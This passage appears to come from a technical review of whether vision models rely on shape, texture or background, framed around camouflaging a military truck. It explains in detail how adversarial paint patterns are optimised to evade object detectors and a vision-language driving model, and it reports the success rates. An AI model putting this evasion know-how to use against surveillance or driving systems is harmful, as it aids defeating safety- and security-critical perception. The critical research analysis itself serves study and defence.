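The shape and texture columns cannot be compared directly, because the alterations removed most of the local shape but only about half of the texture. Burgert and colleagues checked the alterations on 800 ImageNet photographs, using simple measures of fine detail for texture and edge structure for shape. Shuffling on a six-by-six grid left 18% of the shape measure, while the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture measure. A ResNet-50 that keeps 80% of its accuracy with half the texture might keep much less if all of it were removed.

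Stronger smoothing does not solve this, because it also damages shape. Gaussian blur, which averages neighbouring pixels whatever their colour, reduced the texture measure to 35% and the shape measure to 66%. Kim and colleagues also object that the study by Burgert and colleagues does not fully account for low-level texture. Their other objection, that the study depends on ratios, is weaker, because Burgert and colleagues publish each network's accuracy on the original images beside the ratios.

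A further test on everyday photographs weakened two of the three cues (shape, texture and colour) at a time. Networks did best when shape was left intact, worse when texture was, and very badly when colour was. This supports the main conclusion, but the "shape-only" images retained some texture, which could have helped the networks.

Finer distinctions seem to need more texture. When the researchers used all 1,000 ImageNet categories instead of 16 broad ones, the average relative accuracy was 24% after local shuffling and 62% after smoothing. Local shape was still the more important cue in 88% of the categories, with zebras and stone walls among the exceptions. The 62% is well below the 80% in the smaller test, though part of the gap may reflect that test's easy photographs. Even so, a model that only has to tell trucks from aircraft could be much less sensitive to paint than one that has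 to tell two similar trucks apart.

Shuffling also creates new lines where mismatched squares meet. As a control, Burgert and colleagues took the borders of the squares from a shuffled photograph and laid them over the unshuffled one. On an eight-by-eight grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 7% with full shuffling. The lines therefore cannot explain the whole loss, but they reduced this network's accuracy by nearly half even with every part of the object in its proper place. For the modern ResNet-50 on a four-by-four grid, the lines accounted for 13 of the 16 points lost.

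This control appears in an appendix, but it is relevant to camouflage because disruptive paint creates roughly the same sharp false lines across an object. Paint can fool networks that rely on local shape, even if they make little use of texture, because a hard-edged blotch adds a false edge and can hide a real one.

None of these alterations isolates the silhouette. Shuffling an image of a truck breaks up its outer contour, but it also separates the wheels from the cab and moves pieces of road into the sky. Smoothing preserves both the contour and the strong interior edges. Burgert and colleagues did not test a truck with an altered contour and an untouched interior. Their 83% for global shape measures how well a network tolerates misplaced parts, so it does not show how a network would respond to a net that hides the corners of a cargo bed.

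*Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) offers evidence in the other direction from unaltered photographs. It identifies the texture that networks most often associate with each category and finds that they are much more accurate on photographs that contain it. This method avoids the strange appearance of shuffled images, but it shows only a correlation. Photographs that lack a category's usual texture may also show the object from an odd angle or half hidden.

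### Scenes photographed from above

Burgert and colleagues applied the same alterations to five collections of high-resolution overhead images: UC Merced, RSD46-WHU, DeepGlobe, PatternNet and AID. They trained a new ResNet-50 on each. Because the collections have different numbers of categories, they corrected for lucky guesses:

relative accuracy = (accuracy on altered images − chance) / (accuracy on originals − chance)

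With ten categories, chance is 10%. A fall from 90% to 50% accuracy therefore gives (50 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 50%.

These networks relied more on texture and colour than the ones trained on everyday photographs. Smoothing caused substantial losses on all five collections, and greyscale caused notable ones. Shuffling did less harm than it had with everyday photographs. Networks that started from ImageNet training and then learned the overhead images relied somewhat less on texture and colour. Their losses from smoothing or greyscale were up to 20% smaller in some cases, and their losses from shuffling were up to 7% larger.

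These collections mostly label scenes and land cover, with categories such as farmland, beach and residential area, so results on them don't establish that paint would work especially well against overhead recognition of vehicles. A network has to recognise a field from its surface and colour because a field has no characteristic outline, but a truck does have one, and a network that learns to find trucks may rely on quite different cues.

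The alterations would also affect a truck differently, because the bilateral filter averages over an area about 12 pixels across and our satellite truck is only about 8 pixels wide. Unless the windscreen, cab and cargo bed differed strongly in colour, the filter would blend them and remove local shape along with texture.

### Detectors and repainted objects

Theodoridis, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Trapped in texture bias?*, came closer to the case of a painted vehicle. They tested 68 existing models, mostly for instance segmentation, which names each object and marks its exact pixels. The test photographs came from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The researchers used style transfer to give the surface appearance of random paintings to the whole photograph, only the objects, or only the background. When only the objects were changed, each kept a sharp contour and its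 normal surroundings.

Style transfer damages an image slightly even at a strength of zero, when it adds no new texture. Theodoridis and colleagues measured that damage separately. The scores below are average precision as a percentage of the score on unaltered photographs.

| Area altered and objects scored | Processing damage only | Full new texture |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image, all objects | 58% | 18% |
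| Objects only, all objects | 72% | 47% |
| Objects only, large objects | 87% | 56% |
| Background only, large objects | 96% | 101% |
| Background only, small objects | 63% | 63% |

For large objects with new surfaces, processing lowered the average model's score by 13 points, and the new texture lowered it by another 31. The model kept a little over half its score when the contour was intact but the surface was unfamiliar. It did far better than when the painting style covered the whole image and could dissolve the object's edge. The researchers conclude that these models use contour as well as texture. Using random speckle, they also found that the smaller altered area could not explain the difference.

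The 31 points probably overstate what ordinary paint would do. Strong stylisation can erase edges inside an object, such as a windscreen frame, and real paint leaves the windscreen and wheels in place. The measure is also stricter than a detection test, because a segmentation model can lose points by marking the object's pixels inaccurately.

Small objects behaved differently. When the whole image passed through style transfer, their score fell to 19% from processing damage alone and to 4% when the texture was fully replaced. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that the difference between shape and texture disappears for very small objects. Our satellite truck, at 27 by 8 pixels, is well within COCO's "small" group, so it may make little sense to ask whether a detector uses shape or texture in overhead images.

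Three model families, YOLACT++, SOTR and SOLOv2, were the most robust to new textures, and deeper networks generally did better than shallow ones. Models with components designed to preserve object boundaries were no more robust than comparable models without them. How the networks were pre-trained before training on COCO also made little difference. This conflicts with Geirhos and colleagues' view that ImageNet causes texture bias, though COCO may have produced a similar bias. The models all date from 2021 or earlier.

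Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Adversarial Objects*, disrupted shape instead. They swapped random patches three times within the bounding box of each object that the detector EfficientDet-D7 had found, then ran the detector again. Its confidence changed only modestly on average. In one example, it labelled a shark "airplane" both before and after the swaps. Lau and colleagues interpreted this as a bias towards local texture, but the patches also contain fins, edges and other small parts, so the result fits reliance on local shape just as well. Three swaps can also leave much of an object unchanged.

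They also cut out the most confidently detected object in each photograph and placed it on six new backgrounds, such as forest, road and sky. The confidence of a second detector, Mask R-CNN, again changed little. This seems to conflict with the results of Theodoridis and colleagues, whose models lost over a third of their score on small objects when only the background changed. The choice of objects may explain the difference, because the most confidently detected object in a photograph is likely to be large and clear.

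### Infrared images of military vehicles

Published cue-removal tests on visible or infrared military images seem very rare. Attacks on overhead vehicle detectors show that changing a vehicle can defeat a model, but they do not measure which cues the model uses to detect an unchanged one. The closest infrared experiment tests the background and does not change the outline.

Arif, Yong and Mahalanobis (2022), in *Background Invariant Classification on Infrared Imagery by Data Efficient Training*, used 116,640 computer-generated infrared images of a tank, an armoured personnel carrier and a truck. A heat map showed that one network's evidence for "tank" came largely from outside the tank. They therefore devised a two-stage training method. One network learns from images of vehicles on blank backgrounds. A second network takes the full images as input and learns to reproduce the first network's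 internal responses. Its final layers then learn to classify the vehicle.

On test images with unfamiliar heat patterns, a simple network scored 75.2% after ordinary training and 91.7% after this method. With a random solid shade behind each vehicle, the scores were 70.4% and 88.1%. Ignoring the background evidently helped. But replacing the background lowered the ordinary network's score by only about five points, which is within the variation between training runs, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence that it needed the background. Arif and colleagues also cite a clearer result from Sehwag and colleagues, who switched the backgrounds in everyday photographs but kept the objects, and found that accuracy fell from 75% to 46%.

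Computer-generated training images may change which cues a model learns. *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (2026) tested models on versions of automotive near-infrared images that kept mainly shape or mainly texture. On interior images, models trained only on computer-generated images relied more on texture than models trained on real ones. Near-infrared cameras record reflected light, not heat, so these images are only loosely comparable to thermal images of tanks.

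### Radar images with the vehicle removed

Researchers have tested radar recognition directly on military vehicles. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes collected along a flight path into an image of the ground. The best-known SAR test collection is MSTAR, a set of images of ten military vehicles that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the research agency DARPA released in the late 1990s. Modern networks score about 99% on it.

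In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) asked how much of that score comes from the vehicle itself. He trained a ConvNeXt network on whole images, on images with a square around the vehicle blacked out, and on images with everything outside that square blacked out. He repeated the experiment on ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of scene.

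Vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are not always in the centre of the image, so the position of a blacked-out square could reveal the vehicle's type. To test this, Shaya trained another network on the mask alone, with no radar image. The squares were all the same size, so the mask contained no information about the vehicle's outline.

| Test | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle and nearby ground only | Mask only | Chance |
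|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | not needed | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 5.2% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 5.2% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, a network that saw only a 16-pixel frame of ground at the edge of the image identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time. Schumacher and colleagues had already traced high scores to ground clutter shared by the training and test images in 2004 and 2005. ATRNet-STAR has a similar weakness because its standard split divides images at random, and pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are nearly identical. Part of the 63.3% may therefore come from patches of ground that the network saw in training.

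The vehicle alone was also enough for a high score, so the two kinds of information overlap. Shaya trained a separate network for each kind of input, which shows how much information the background contains but not how far a network trained on whole images uses it. In an earlier experiment that Shaya cites, Belloni and colleagues altered the input to a network already trained on whole images. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 33% without the background and to 27% without the vehicle.

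Belloni and colleagues measured reliance directly, but black areas were unfamiliar to their network and probably caused some of the loss. Shaya avoided that problem by retraining, but could then no longer measure reliance directly. Burgert and colleagues did not retrain their networks on shuffled or smoothed pictures, so their figures have the same uncertainty as Belloni's.

Testing on new scenes gives better evidence of reliance on the background. Shaya trained networks on the two simple ATRNet-STAR scenes and tested them on factories, city streets and woodland. Whole-image accuracy fell from 96.8% on the training scenes to 22.8% on the new ones. A network that had never seen the wider background did eight points better on the new scenes, because the background had become misleading. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, did not solve the problem, scoring 16.8% on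 whole images from new scenes and 26.1% with the background removed.

Shaya's square also includes some ground and the radar shadow, the dark area behind a vehicle that the beam cannot reach. Heiligers and Huizing, whom he cites, used tighter masks on MSTAR and reported 77.0% accuracy from the shadow alone. A radar shadow shows little except the vehicle's projected outline, so the shadow test is probably the closest thing to a silhouette test on military vehicles.

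These percentages do not apply to camera images. Brightness in a radar image depends on how surfaces reflect microwaves, so a sharp metal corner can appear brighter than the rest of a vehicle, and "texture" refers more to the speckle of soil and grass than to painted patterns. Results based on MSTAR's ground clutter also don't show which backgrounds a model has learned from satellite or drone photographs.

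The controls still apply to camouflage trials. If a camera-based model still identifies a truck after it is painted, the paint may have left its outline visible, or the model may have recognised the gravel under it. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by photographing the same spot without the truck, and the truck in places absent from the training images.

Experiments must also control for viewing angle. With the amount of training data held constant, Shaya's networks averaged 57% accuracy when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Accuracy fell further for vehicles that had no training images at the test angle when other vehicles did. At a 45-degree gap, the networks identified these vehicles correctly in 9.0% of images and mislabelled them as one of those other vehicles in 89.5%. A vehicle missing from the training images at the test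 angle would therefore appear well camouflaged even without camouflage paint.

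## Simulation studies that optimise a vehicle's surface pattern

In a simulator, researchers can photograph a plain truck and a painted one from the same position, in the same light and against the same background. Any difference in the detector's score then comes from the paint. A simulator can also easily produce thousands of these pictures, so researchers use it to design patterns as well as to test them.

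### How a program designs a pattern

The program needs a 3D model of the vehicle, made of a mesh of small flat faces, and a flat image T that wraps round it. It can change only T. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical cycle. The program picks a camera angle and distance. A renderer works out which point of T appears at each pixel and draws the vehicle. The program then pastes the drawing over a background from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and gives the picture to a detector.

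The program works backwards from the detector's score, through the detector and the renderer, to calculate the gradient, which is how much the score would rise or fall if each pixel of T became slightly redder, greener or bluer. It then changes every pixel's colour slightly in the direction that lowers the score, and starts again with new camera positions. In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran 20,000 of these cycles with eight pictures in each.

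They write the goal in a form that most of the field uses:

minimise over T: E[ L( F( I(T, c) ), y ) ]

Here c is one combination of camera angle, distance and lighting, and I(T, c) is the finished picture. F is the detector, y is the correct label and box, and L is a number that falls as the detector becomes less confident in the correct answer. E is the average over all combinations.

Athalye and colleagues introduced this averaging in 2018 as "expectation over transformation". A pattern designed for a single picture can depend on exact pixel values, which change as soon as the truck turns or a cloud passes. When the program averages over many views, it keeps a change to T only if the change helps across most of them.

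Some invented scores for three patterns on our truck show both the benefit and a weakness:

| Pattern | Front | Side | Rear | Above | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, designed for the front view only | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses pattern A only from the front. Averaging correctly ranks B above A, but it also ranks B above C, even though the detector still finds B from the side and never finds C. Lou and colleagues observed this problem in three earlier methods, all of which failed at similar camera angles.

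### Early solutions, 2019 to 2023

Ordinary simulators produce pictures but no gradients, so in *CAMOU* (2019) Zhang, Foroosh and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate both the simulator and the detector, predicting the detection score for a given camouflage pattern. They searched for a pattern that lowered the predicted score, tested it in the real simulator, used the results to improve the network, and repeated the process. The search is limited by how accurately the network imitates the simulator and detector.

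Later researchers replaced the imitation with a differentiable renderer, which draws a 3D model and also calculates how each pixel would change if the model's surface changed. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* that ordinary renderers can't do this reliably because a pixel at an object's edge switches abruptly from vehicle to background, which gives no useful gradient. Their renderer makes the transition gradual.

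Once gradients were available, researchers could run white-box attacks, in which the designer has access to the detector's internal calculations. In 2022, Wang and colleagues published the Full-coverage Camouflage Attack (FCA), which optimised the paint over a car's whole body. CAMOU had also covered the whole car, but some other early patterns covered only part of it and could fail when the camera moved to a different angle.

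Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *ACTIVE*, found that the effect of FCA's pattern depended heavily on the renderer. In FCA's own renderer, the pattern lowered the YOLOv3 detector's average precision to 52.1%. In Unreal Engine 4, a more realistic graphics program, average precision was 92.3% with the pattern, against 99.6% for an ordinary car. Suryanto and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to reflections from the car's metallic finish, which hid most of the pattern and which FCA's renderer didn't reproduce.

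Their own method, ACTIVE, was meant to produce one pattern for many vehicles. It projected T onto the bodywork from three directions instead of wrapping it round one particular car, so the same image fitted any shape. The program averaged over five car models as well as over camera positions. It also lowered the highest score for any class, because a car that a detector labels a "bus" has still been detected. Further terms in L favoured smooth patches of colour and colours common in the background.

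Suryanto and colleagues compared their pattern with earlier ones, a random pattern and what they call naive camouflage. They designed it against the detector YOLOv3, and the program had no access to the other three detectors. The figures are average precision for the car, in per cent.

| Surface | YOLOv3 | SSD | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 90.7 | 92.2 | 87.8 | 94.3 |
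| Random pattern | 70.0 | 79.0 | 74.4 | 69.1 |
| Naive camouflage | 60.3 | 59.5 | 58.7 | 67.2 |
| CAMOU | 59.2 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 62.3 |
| FCA | 76.9 | 76.4 | 74.1 | 80.3 |
| ACTIVE | 19.5 | 33.6 | 41.7 | 45.1 |

In this test, FCA's optimised pattern did no better overall than a random one, and CAMOU did no better than naive camouflage. A competitor measured both methods, so the results may understate how well they work. The ACTIVE pattern clearly beat the controls on all four detectors, but its lead over the random pattern was about 51 points on YOLOv3 and only 24 on Mask R-CNN.

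A second test of ACTIVE used five new car models, new scenes and five more detectors that had played no part in the design. ACTIVE's pattern lowered average precision on YOLOv7 from 92.5% to 41.6%, while a random pattern lowered it to 85.7%. On Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, ACTIVE's pattern lowered it from 83.8% to 14.7%, but the random pattern also lowered it to 47.8%. So more than half of ACTIVE's apparent success against Deformable DETR could come from the paint being unfamiliar. In all, Suryanto and colleagues tested 15 models, including some that label every pixel instead of drawing boxes.

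The physical check used two Tesla cars 3D-printed at one-tenth scale, one of them wrapped in the pattern. YOLOv3's average precision was 90.8% for the ordinary car and 8.8% for the wrapped one. On four other detectors, scores fell from between 81% and 96% to between 26% and 49%. The comparison car was ordinary rather than randomly painted, so these figures don't separate the effect of optimisation from the effect of unfamiliar paint.

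### A military truck in ordinary and optimised camouflage

Most of these studies use civilian cars, but Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli (2024), in *TACO*, used a model of the M923, a US military truck, in Unreal Engine 5. They optimised the pattern only on the parts that soldiers would normally paint, such as the bodywork and the tarpaulin, and left the wheels, bumper and exhaust stacks unchanged. They placed the cameras 5 to 35 metres from the truck.

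To make the paint look right in each scene, they also rendered the truck in plain grey. The grey varied with the light and shadow on the vehicle, and a neural network used these variations to shade the pattern. The network had to learn to shade many kinds of surfaces, so its training textures included Van Gogh paintings and random noise.

The program designed the pattern against YOLOv8. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which each detector found the truck. Dimitriu and colleagues treated cars and trucks as one class, so a detector that labelled the truck a car still counted as finding it.

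| Surface | YOLOv8 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colour | 74.5 | 72.6 | 62.0 | 86.9 | 74.8 | 66.8 |
| Common military pattern | 82.4 | 73.8 | 65.6 | 82.3 | 77.2 | 70.5 |
| Random pixels | 68.1 | 73.1 | 56.1 | 84.4 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
| Optimised pattern | 1.0 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 35.6 | 55.1 | 32.5 |

The military pattern made the truck easier for five of the six detectors to find. For cars, by contrast, naive camouflage lowered YOLOv3's average precision by about 30 points. Perhaps the detectors' training photographs included camouflaged trucks but few camouflaged cars. The two patterns also differed, so neither result shows how well ordinary camouflage works in general.

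Random pixels also had little effect, but they are a weak control. From 20 metres away, pixel-sized noise blurs into a nearly uniform colour, while the optimised pattern's larger patches remain visible. A fairer control would randomly arrange patches of the same size and colours as those in the optimised pattern.

Still, these two rows are better evidence about the use of shape than the optimised row. Changing the paint while leaving the outline, wheels and bumper in place barely affected most of the detectors. This agrees with Burgert and colleagues' finding that networks sorting objects into broad categories rely mainly on local shape. The optimised pattern shows that the right paint can override those cues, but not that the detectors normally depend on paint.

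Transfer, meaning success against a detector the pattern was not designed on, varied widely. FCOS still found the truck in 55% of pictures, although its average precision had fallen from 63.6% to 24.1%. Average precision alone therefore overstates how well the truck was hidden from FCOS.

The YOLOv8 result is also in some doubt. Dimitriu and colleagues divided 25 truck positions into 17 for training and 8 for testing, with 1,000 pictures of each. But they then write that they optimised the pattern on the "8000 unseen samples", which matches the size of the test set. If those were the same pictures, the 1% detection rate does not show that the pattern works in new scenes. The results for the other five detectors would have the same problem, although the program never had access to those models.

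YOLOv8 sometimes falsely detected objects in empty ground near the painted truck. In a surveillance system with human analysts, such detections could draw attention to the place the paint was supposed to protect.

### Patterns that hold up across distances and angles

By 2025 the main technical problem had shifted from obtaining gradients to combining them. Liang and colleagues identified two difficulties. A picture of a nearby car updates more points of T than a picture of a distant car, because the car fills more pixels. The points updated from a distant car are also scattered, with gaps between them. The team fills these gaps by copying each update to neighbouring points within a fixed radius that received none.

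The other difficulty is that gradients from different views can conflict. Suppose T has only two colour values, and the gradient is (2, 0) from a side view of the truck and (−1, 1) from a front view. The plain average is (0.5, 0.5), so the front view cancels half of the side view's contribution to the first value.

Liang and colleagues begin with the view in which the pattern is failing most, here the side. They then remove from the front view's gradient whatever runs along the side view's direction:

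(−1, 1) − (−2/4) × (2, 0) = (0, 1)

The average of (2, 0) and (0, 1) is (1, 0.5), and the side view keeps its full effect. With more views, the program repeats the subtraction for each one in turn.

Average precision on YOLOv3, the detector used to design the pattern, fell from 90.2% for an ordinary car to 2.2% for the patterned one across eight camera heights. The best earlier pattern in the comparison, RAUCA, gave 13.2%. Most of the improvement came from filling the gaps, which alone lowered the score from 11.8% to 3.5%. The patterned car averaged 2.5% across distances from 5 to 15 metres and 2.9% across five kinds of simulated weather. The abstract describes the gains as increases in attack success rate, but the tables report average precision, a different measure.

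The results by camera height are evidence about which cues detectors use. Average precision was 12.5% with the camera level with the car, but zero from 15 degrees upwards. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the tyres, which the program could not repaint and which are more visible from low down. The older patterns they tested for comparison mostly showed the same trend.

This report counts a tyre as local shape, and a detector could plausibly rely on it when the bodywork is misleading. However, Liang and colleagues did not test a car with its tyres hidden, and raising the camera also changes the outline and the visible area of paint. YOLOv3 scored only 45.3% on the ordinary car from 60 degrees above, so part of the pattern's success at steep angles reflects a detector that was already performing poorly.

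### Better lighting and harder views

Lou and colleagues tried to improve both the pictures and the averaging. They replaced the usual mesh with Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as a cloud of small, soft-edged, coloured blobs. A program adjusts the blobs until they reproduce photographs of the object taken from every side, so the method can model a particular real vehicle. It is also fast, realistic and differentiable.

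In its usual form, though, each blob may change colour with the viewing direction. An optimiser can then give the same spot on the car one colour from the left and another from the right, which no paint can do. Lou and colleagues gave each blob a fixed surface colour and modelled its roughness, metallic shine and orientation separately, so they could change the light without changing the paint. A second network altered the background to match the new light.

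To deal with the weakness of averaging, their program keeps a running record of how badly the pattern does in each combination of angle, distance and light. It chooses difficult combinations more often, with probability proportional to e^(s/τ), where s is the recorded difficulty and τ controls the strength of the preference. If s equals the detection score in our invented table and τ is 1, the value they used, the program would choose pattern B's side view (0.70) about 1.7 times as often as its rear view (0.15). Lou and colleagues show mathematically that this sampling minimises a smooth approximation of the worst-case score instead of the average.

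The 4,320 test pictures for each pattern covered six weather conditions, four distances up to 20 metres and camera angles from level to directly overhead. The average precision of YOLOv3, again the detector used in the design, fell from 52.5% for the ordinary car to 2.3% with the optimised pattern. It was 6.5% without the preference for difficult views and 8.2% without the separation of light from paint.

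This study and the gradient calibration study tested their patterns on the same kinds of unseen detector, though Liang and colleagues used the original DETR and Lou and colleagues used Deformable DETR. The table gives average precision in per cent.

| Test | YOLOv3 (design) | YOLOX | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | DETR type | PVT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient calibration, ordinary car | 90.2 | 95.3 | 95.7 | 97.7 | 97.6 | 90.4 |
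| Gradient calibration, optimised | 2.2 | 22.7 | 14.6 | 28.1 | 6.3 | 28.3 |
| R-PGA, ordinary car | 52.5 | 74.0 | 57.1 | 62.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 |
| R-PGA, optimised | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 25.2 |

R-PGA's pattern transferred almost perfectly to four of the five unseen detectors. The exception was PVT, a transformer-based detector, which was also the least affected by the gradient calibration pattern. Neither comparison includes a random pattern, so it is unclear how much of the drop in detection any unusual paint pattern would have caused.

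Lou and colleagues also tested two more recent models, DINO and GLIP, which were much harder to fool. DINO's average precision fell from 89.9% to 74.2% and GLIP's from 93.9% to 67.5%. They describe the two as vision foundation models and call this result "effectively compromising" such systems, which is too strong for models that kept 83% and 72% of their scores. An older detector like YOLOv3 is convenient for comparing methods, but near-zero scores on it are a poor guide to how a pattern would perform against a newer model.

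A printed version on a 1:24 toy car was also less effective than the simulation suggested, lowering YOLOv3 from 91.3% to 28.4%.

### Designing against several detectors at once

A pattern tuned to one detector may exploit a quirk that other detectors lack, so Liu and colleagues designed theirs against four: YOLOv3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet. The program picked detectors whose gradients were as different as possible. If two detectors' gradients would change T in nearly the same way, the cosine of the angle between them is close to 1, and the second detector adds little information.

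Different gradients also conflict more. Liu and colleagues divide T into small squares and rebalance the gradients within each square, because the detectors' gradients may align on a car's roof but conflict on its doors. They give more weight to detectors that the pattern has not yet fooled. The program lowers the detection scores and also dampens the response to the car in the middle layers of each network. Liu and colleagues reason that different detectors have more in common in these layers than in their final outputs.

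The test used 20 simulated locations that had played no part in the design, at distances from 5 to 40 metres. Liu and colleagues counted a success whenever the detector's confidence in the car fell below 50%:

| Detectors | Simulation | 1:18 physical model |
|---|---|---|
| The four used in the design | 76.8% | 65.7% |
| Unseen convolutional networks | 82.1% | 72.8% |
| Unseen transformers | 80.0% | 70.6% |

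The pattern did slightly better on unseen detectors than on the four used to design it, which shows that it was not tied to the peculiarities of one model. The comparison doesn't show that the pattern transfers without loss, because the two groups contain different models, and Liu and colleagues had picked an unusually varied and demanding set for the design. The definition of success is also generous, because a distant car that the detector would have missed in any paint could fall below 50% and count as a success.

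The variety of detectors a pattern was designed against mattered more than their number. A pattern designed against two closely related detectors, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, transferred far worse than patterns designed against dissimilar pairs. Adding a third and then a fourth detector improved transfer each time, but a fifth added almost nothing. Leaving out the middle-layer term reduced success on unseen convolutional networks from 82.1% to 68.8%, and on unseen transformers from 80.0% to 64.9%.

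This means a defender gains less protection from keeping its detector secret. An opponent who doesn't know which detector a system uses can design a pattern against several public ones and hope they share its weaknesses. But Liu and colleagues tested only public detectors, so the experiment can't show how well this would work against a private model trained on military images.

Side views were also the most difficult in this study, particularly at low angles. Liu and colleagues think this is mainly because side views show more unpainted surface, which fits Liang and colleagues' explanation about tyres.

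### Vision-language models that give driving advice

Vision-language models answer in sentences, so there is no single detection score for a program to lower. In *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead targeted the stages before the language model, where an image network turns the picture into lists of numbers and a layer called a projector converts them into a form the language model can use. Their program changed a car's paint to make these numbers as different as possible from those for the unpainted car. It did not use the text of any question, so the same pattern could affect the answers to many questions.

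The target was Dolphins, a model that describes road scenes and recommends driving actions. Kong and colleagues devised their own success rates for three kinds of task:

| Pattern | Planning | Prediction | Perception | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RAUCA, designed for detectors | 14% | 40% | 18% | 24% |
| Optimised for Dolphins | 78% | 56% | 28% | 54% |

Perception is the closest of the three to target recognition, and it was the least affected. Paint that changes a model's driving advice may leave its description of the vehicle mostly unchanged, so the 54% average overstates the effect on target recognition.

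Kong and colleagues counted none of Dolphins' answers as a successful attack when the car had random paint, but the paint still changed the wording of those answers considerably. On standard measures of text similarity, where 1 means an identical answer, random paint lowered the average to 0.60 and the optimised pattern lowered it to 0.41.

The abstract mentions various driving models, but the reported results cover only Dolphins. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the attack works mainly in white-box conditions. The results are evidence that surface patterns can disturb this type of model when the designer has full access to it, but they provide little evidence about the many vision-language models whose internals are private.

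### How far the simulated figures can be trusted

Several research groups have tested the same patterns on YOLOv3, so readers can check how stable the results are. The columns below come from studies by Suryanto and colleagues (2023), Liang and colleagues (2025) and Lou and colleagues (2026). The table shows what percentage of the detector's score on an ordinary car remained after painting, because that original score differed so much between studies.

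| Pattern | 2023 test | 2025 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA | 85% | 58% | 95% |
| ACTIVE | 22% | 36% | 37% |
| RAUCA | n/a | 15% | 36% |
| Gradient calibration | n/a | 2% | 23% |
| R-PGA | n/a | n/a | 4% |

ACTIVE and gradient calibration each did best in their own designers' tests. A second table in Lou and colleagues' paper gives different figures for these two, apparently because some columns are out of order, and those figures would make the gap larger. The three tests used different angles, distances and weather, and researchers may have had to convert a rival's pattern to another format. Although all of the figures come from CARLA and one of the most studied detectors in the field, FCA's measured effect ranges from substantial to almost none. A single published percentage is therefore weak evidence of how well a method works, but the general ranking of older and newer methods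 is fairly consistent.

A simulator gives researchers control over whatever it models. Researchers can hold the camera still while the sun moves, repeat a scene with different paint, and get the exact position of every vehicle. It is harder to notice what the simulator leaves out. FCA's pattern seemed to work until a better renderer added reflections. Mud, faded paint, loose equipment and the camera's own processing may each weaken a pattern in a similar way. Printing and real weather also make patterns less effective.

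The test conditions also limit how far these results apply to military recognition. The detectors were mostly trained on COCO's everyday photographs, not on images of military vehicles. The cameras were 5 to 40 metres away, where a vehicle fills a large part of the picture. In the satellite image of our truck, most of an optimised pattern's detail would be averaged out. Even at short range, Liang and colleagues' pattern became slightly less effective with distance, as average precision rose from 1.2% at 5 metres to 3.9% at 15 metres.

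## Simulation studies that change a vehicle's outline

A painted pattern loses its detail with distance, but a large change to a vehicle's outline can remain visible. A panel that sticks out a metre from a truck's side is about three pixels wide in a satellite image with 0.3-metre pixels. Few researchers have tested such changes. *SABER* (2025) reports that early work with 3D models altered both their textures and their vertices, the corner points that define a model's shape, and that later research on hiding vehicles focused mainly on their surfaces. The *SABER* method leaves the vehicles unchanged and adds a separate object that disrupts their detection.

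### How attachments, nets and viewing angle differ from paint

Paint can make a truck's outline less distinct where its colour matches the ground beside it, but the match may fail when the truck moves or the light changes. An attachment changes the shape of the outline against any background. Tyres laid on an aircraft's wings change the surface seen from above but barely alter its outline.

A net can do more than a panel. It can stretch from the truck's cab to the cargo bed and close the gap between them. It can also drape to the ground, replacing square corners with slopes and covering the wheels and the dark area under the chassis. Both nets and panels change the shape of the truck's shadow, which paint cannot do. However, they can only add to the outline, so they make the truck larger and possibly easier to notice, even if it is harder to identify.

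The truck's silhouette changes with the viewing angle, even when the truck itself doesn't. From directly above, it is a rectangle of 8 by 2.5 metres. From the front, it is 2.5 metres wide and, if we assume the truck is 3 metres tall, 3 metres high. From the side, it shows the cab, the gap and the wheels. A model that relies on outline has to learn all of these views.

### Deforming cars in overhead images

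Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory, made the fullest comparison of paint and outline. The experiment that tested their coarse block patterns for cars also changed the shape of the bodywork. In the simulated aerial photographs, each pixel is 12.5 centimetres across on the ground, so a car 1.8 metres wide is about 14 pixels wide.

The researchers trained a copy of each of three detectors on computer-generated scenes, which they made by removing the real vehicles from satellite photographs and placing 3D cars over the images. Two of the detectors, RetinaNet and YOLOv5, find and label objects in a single pass. The third, Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies them.

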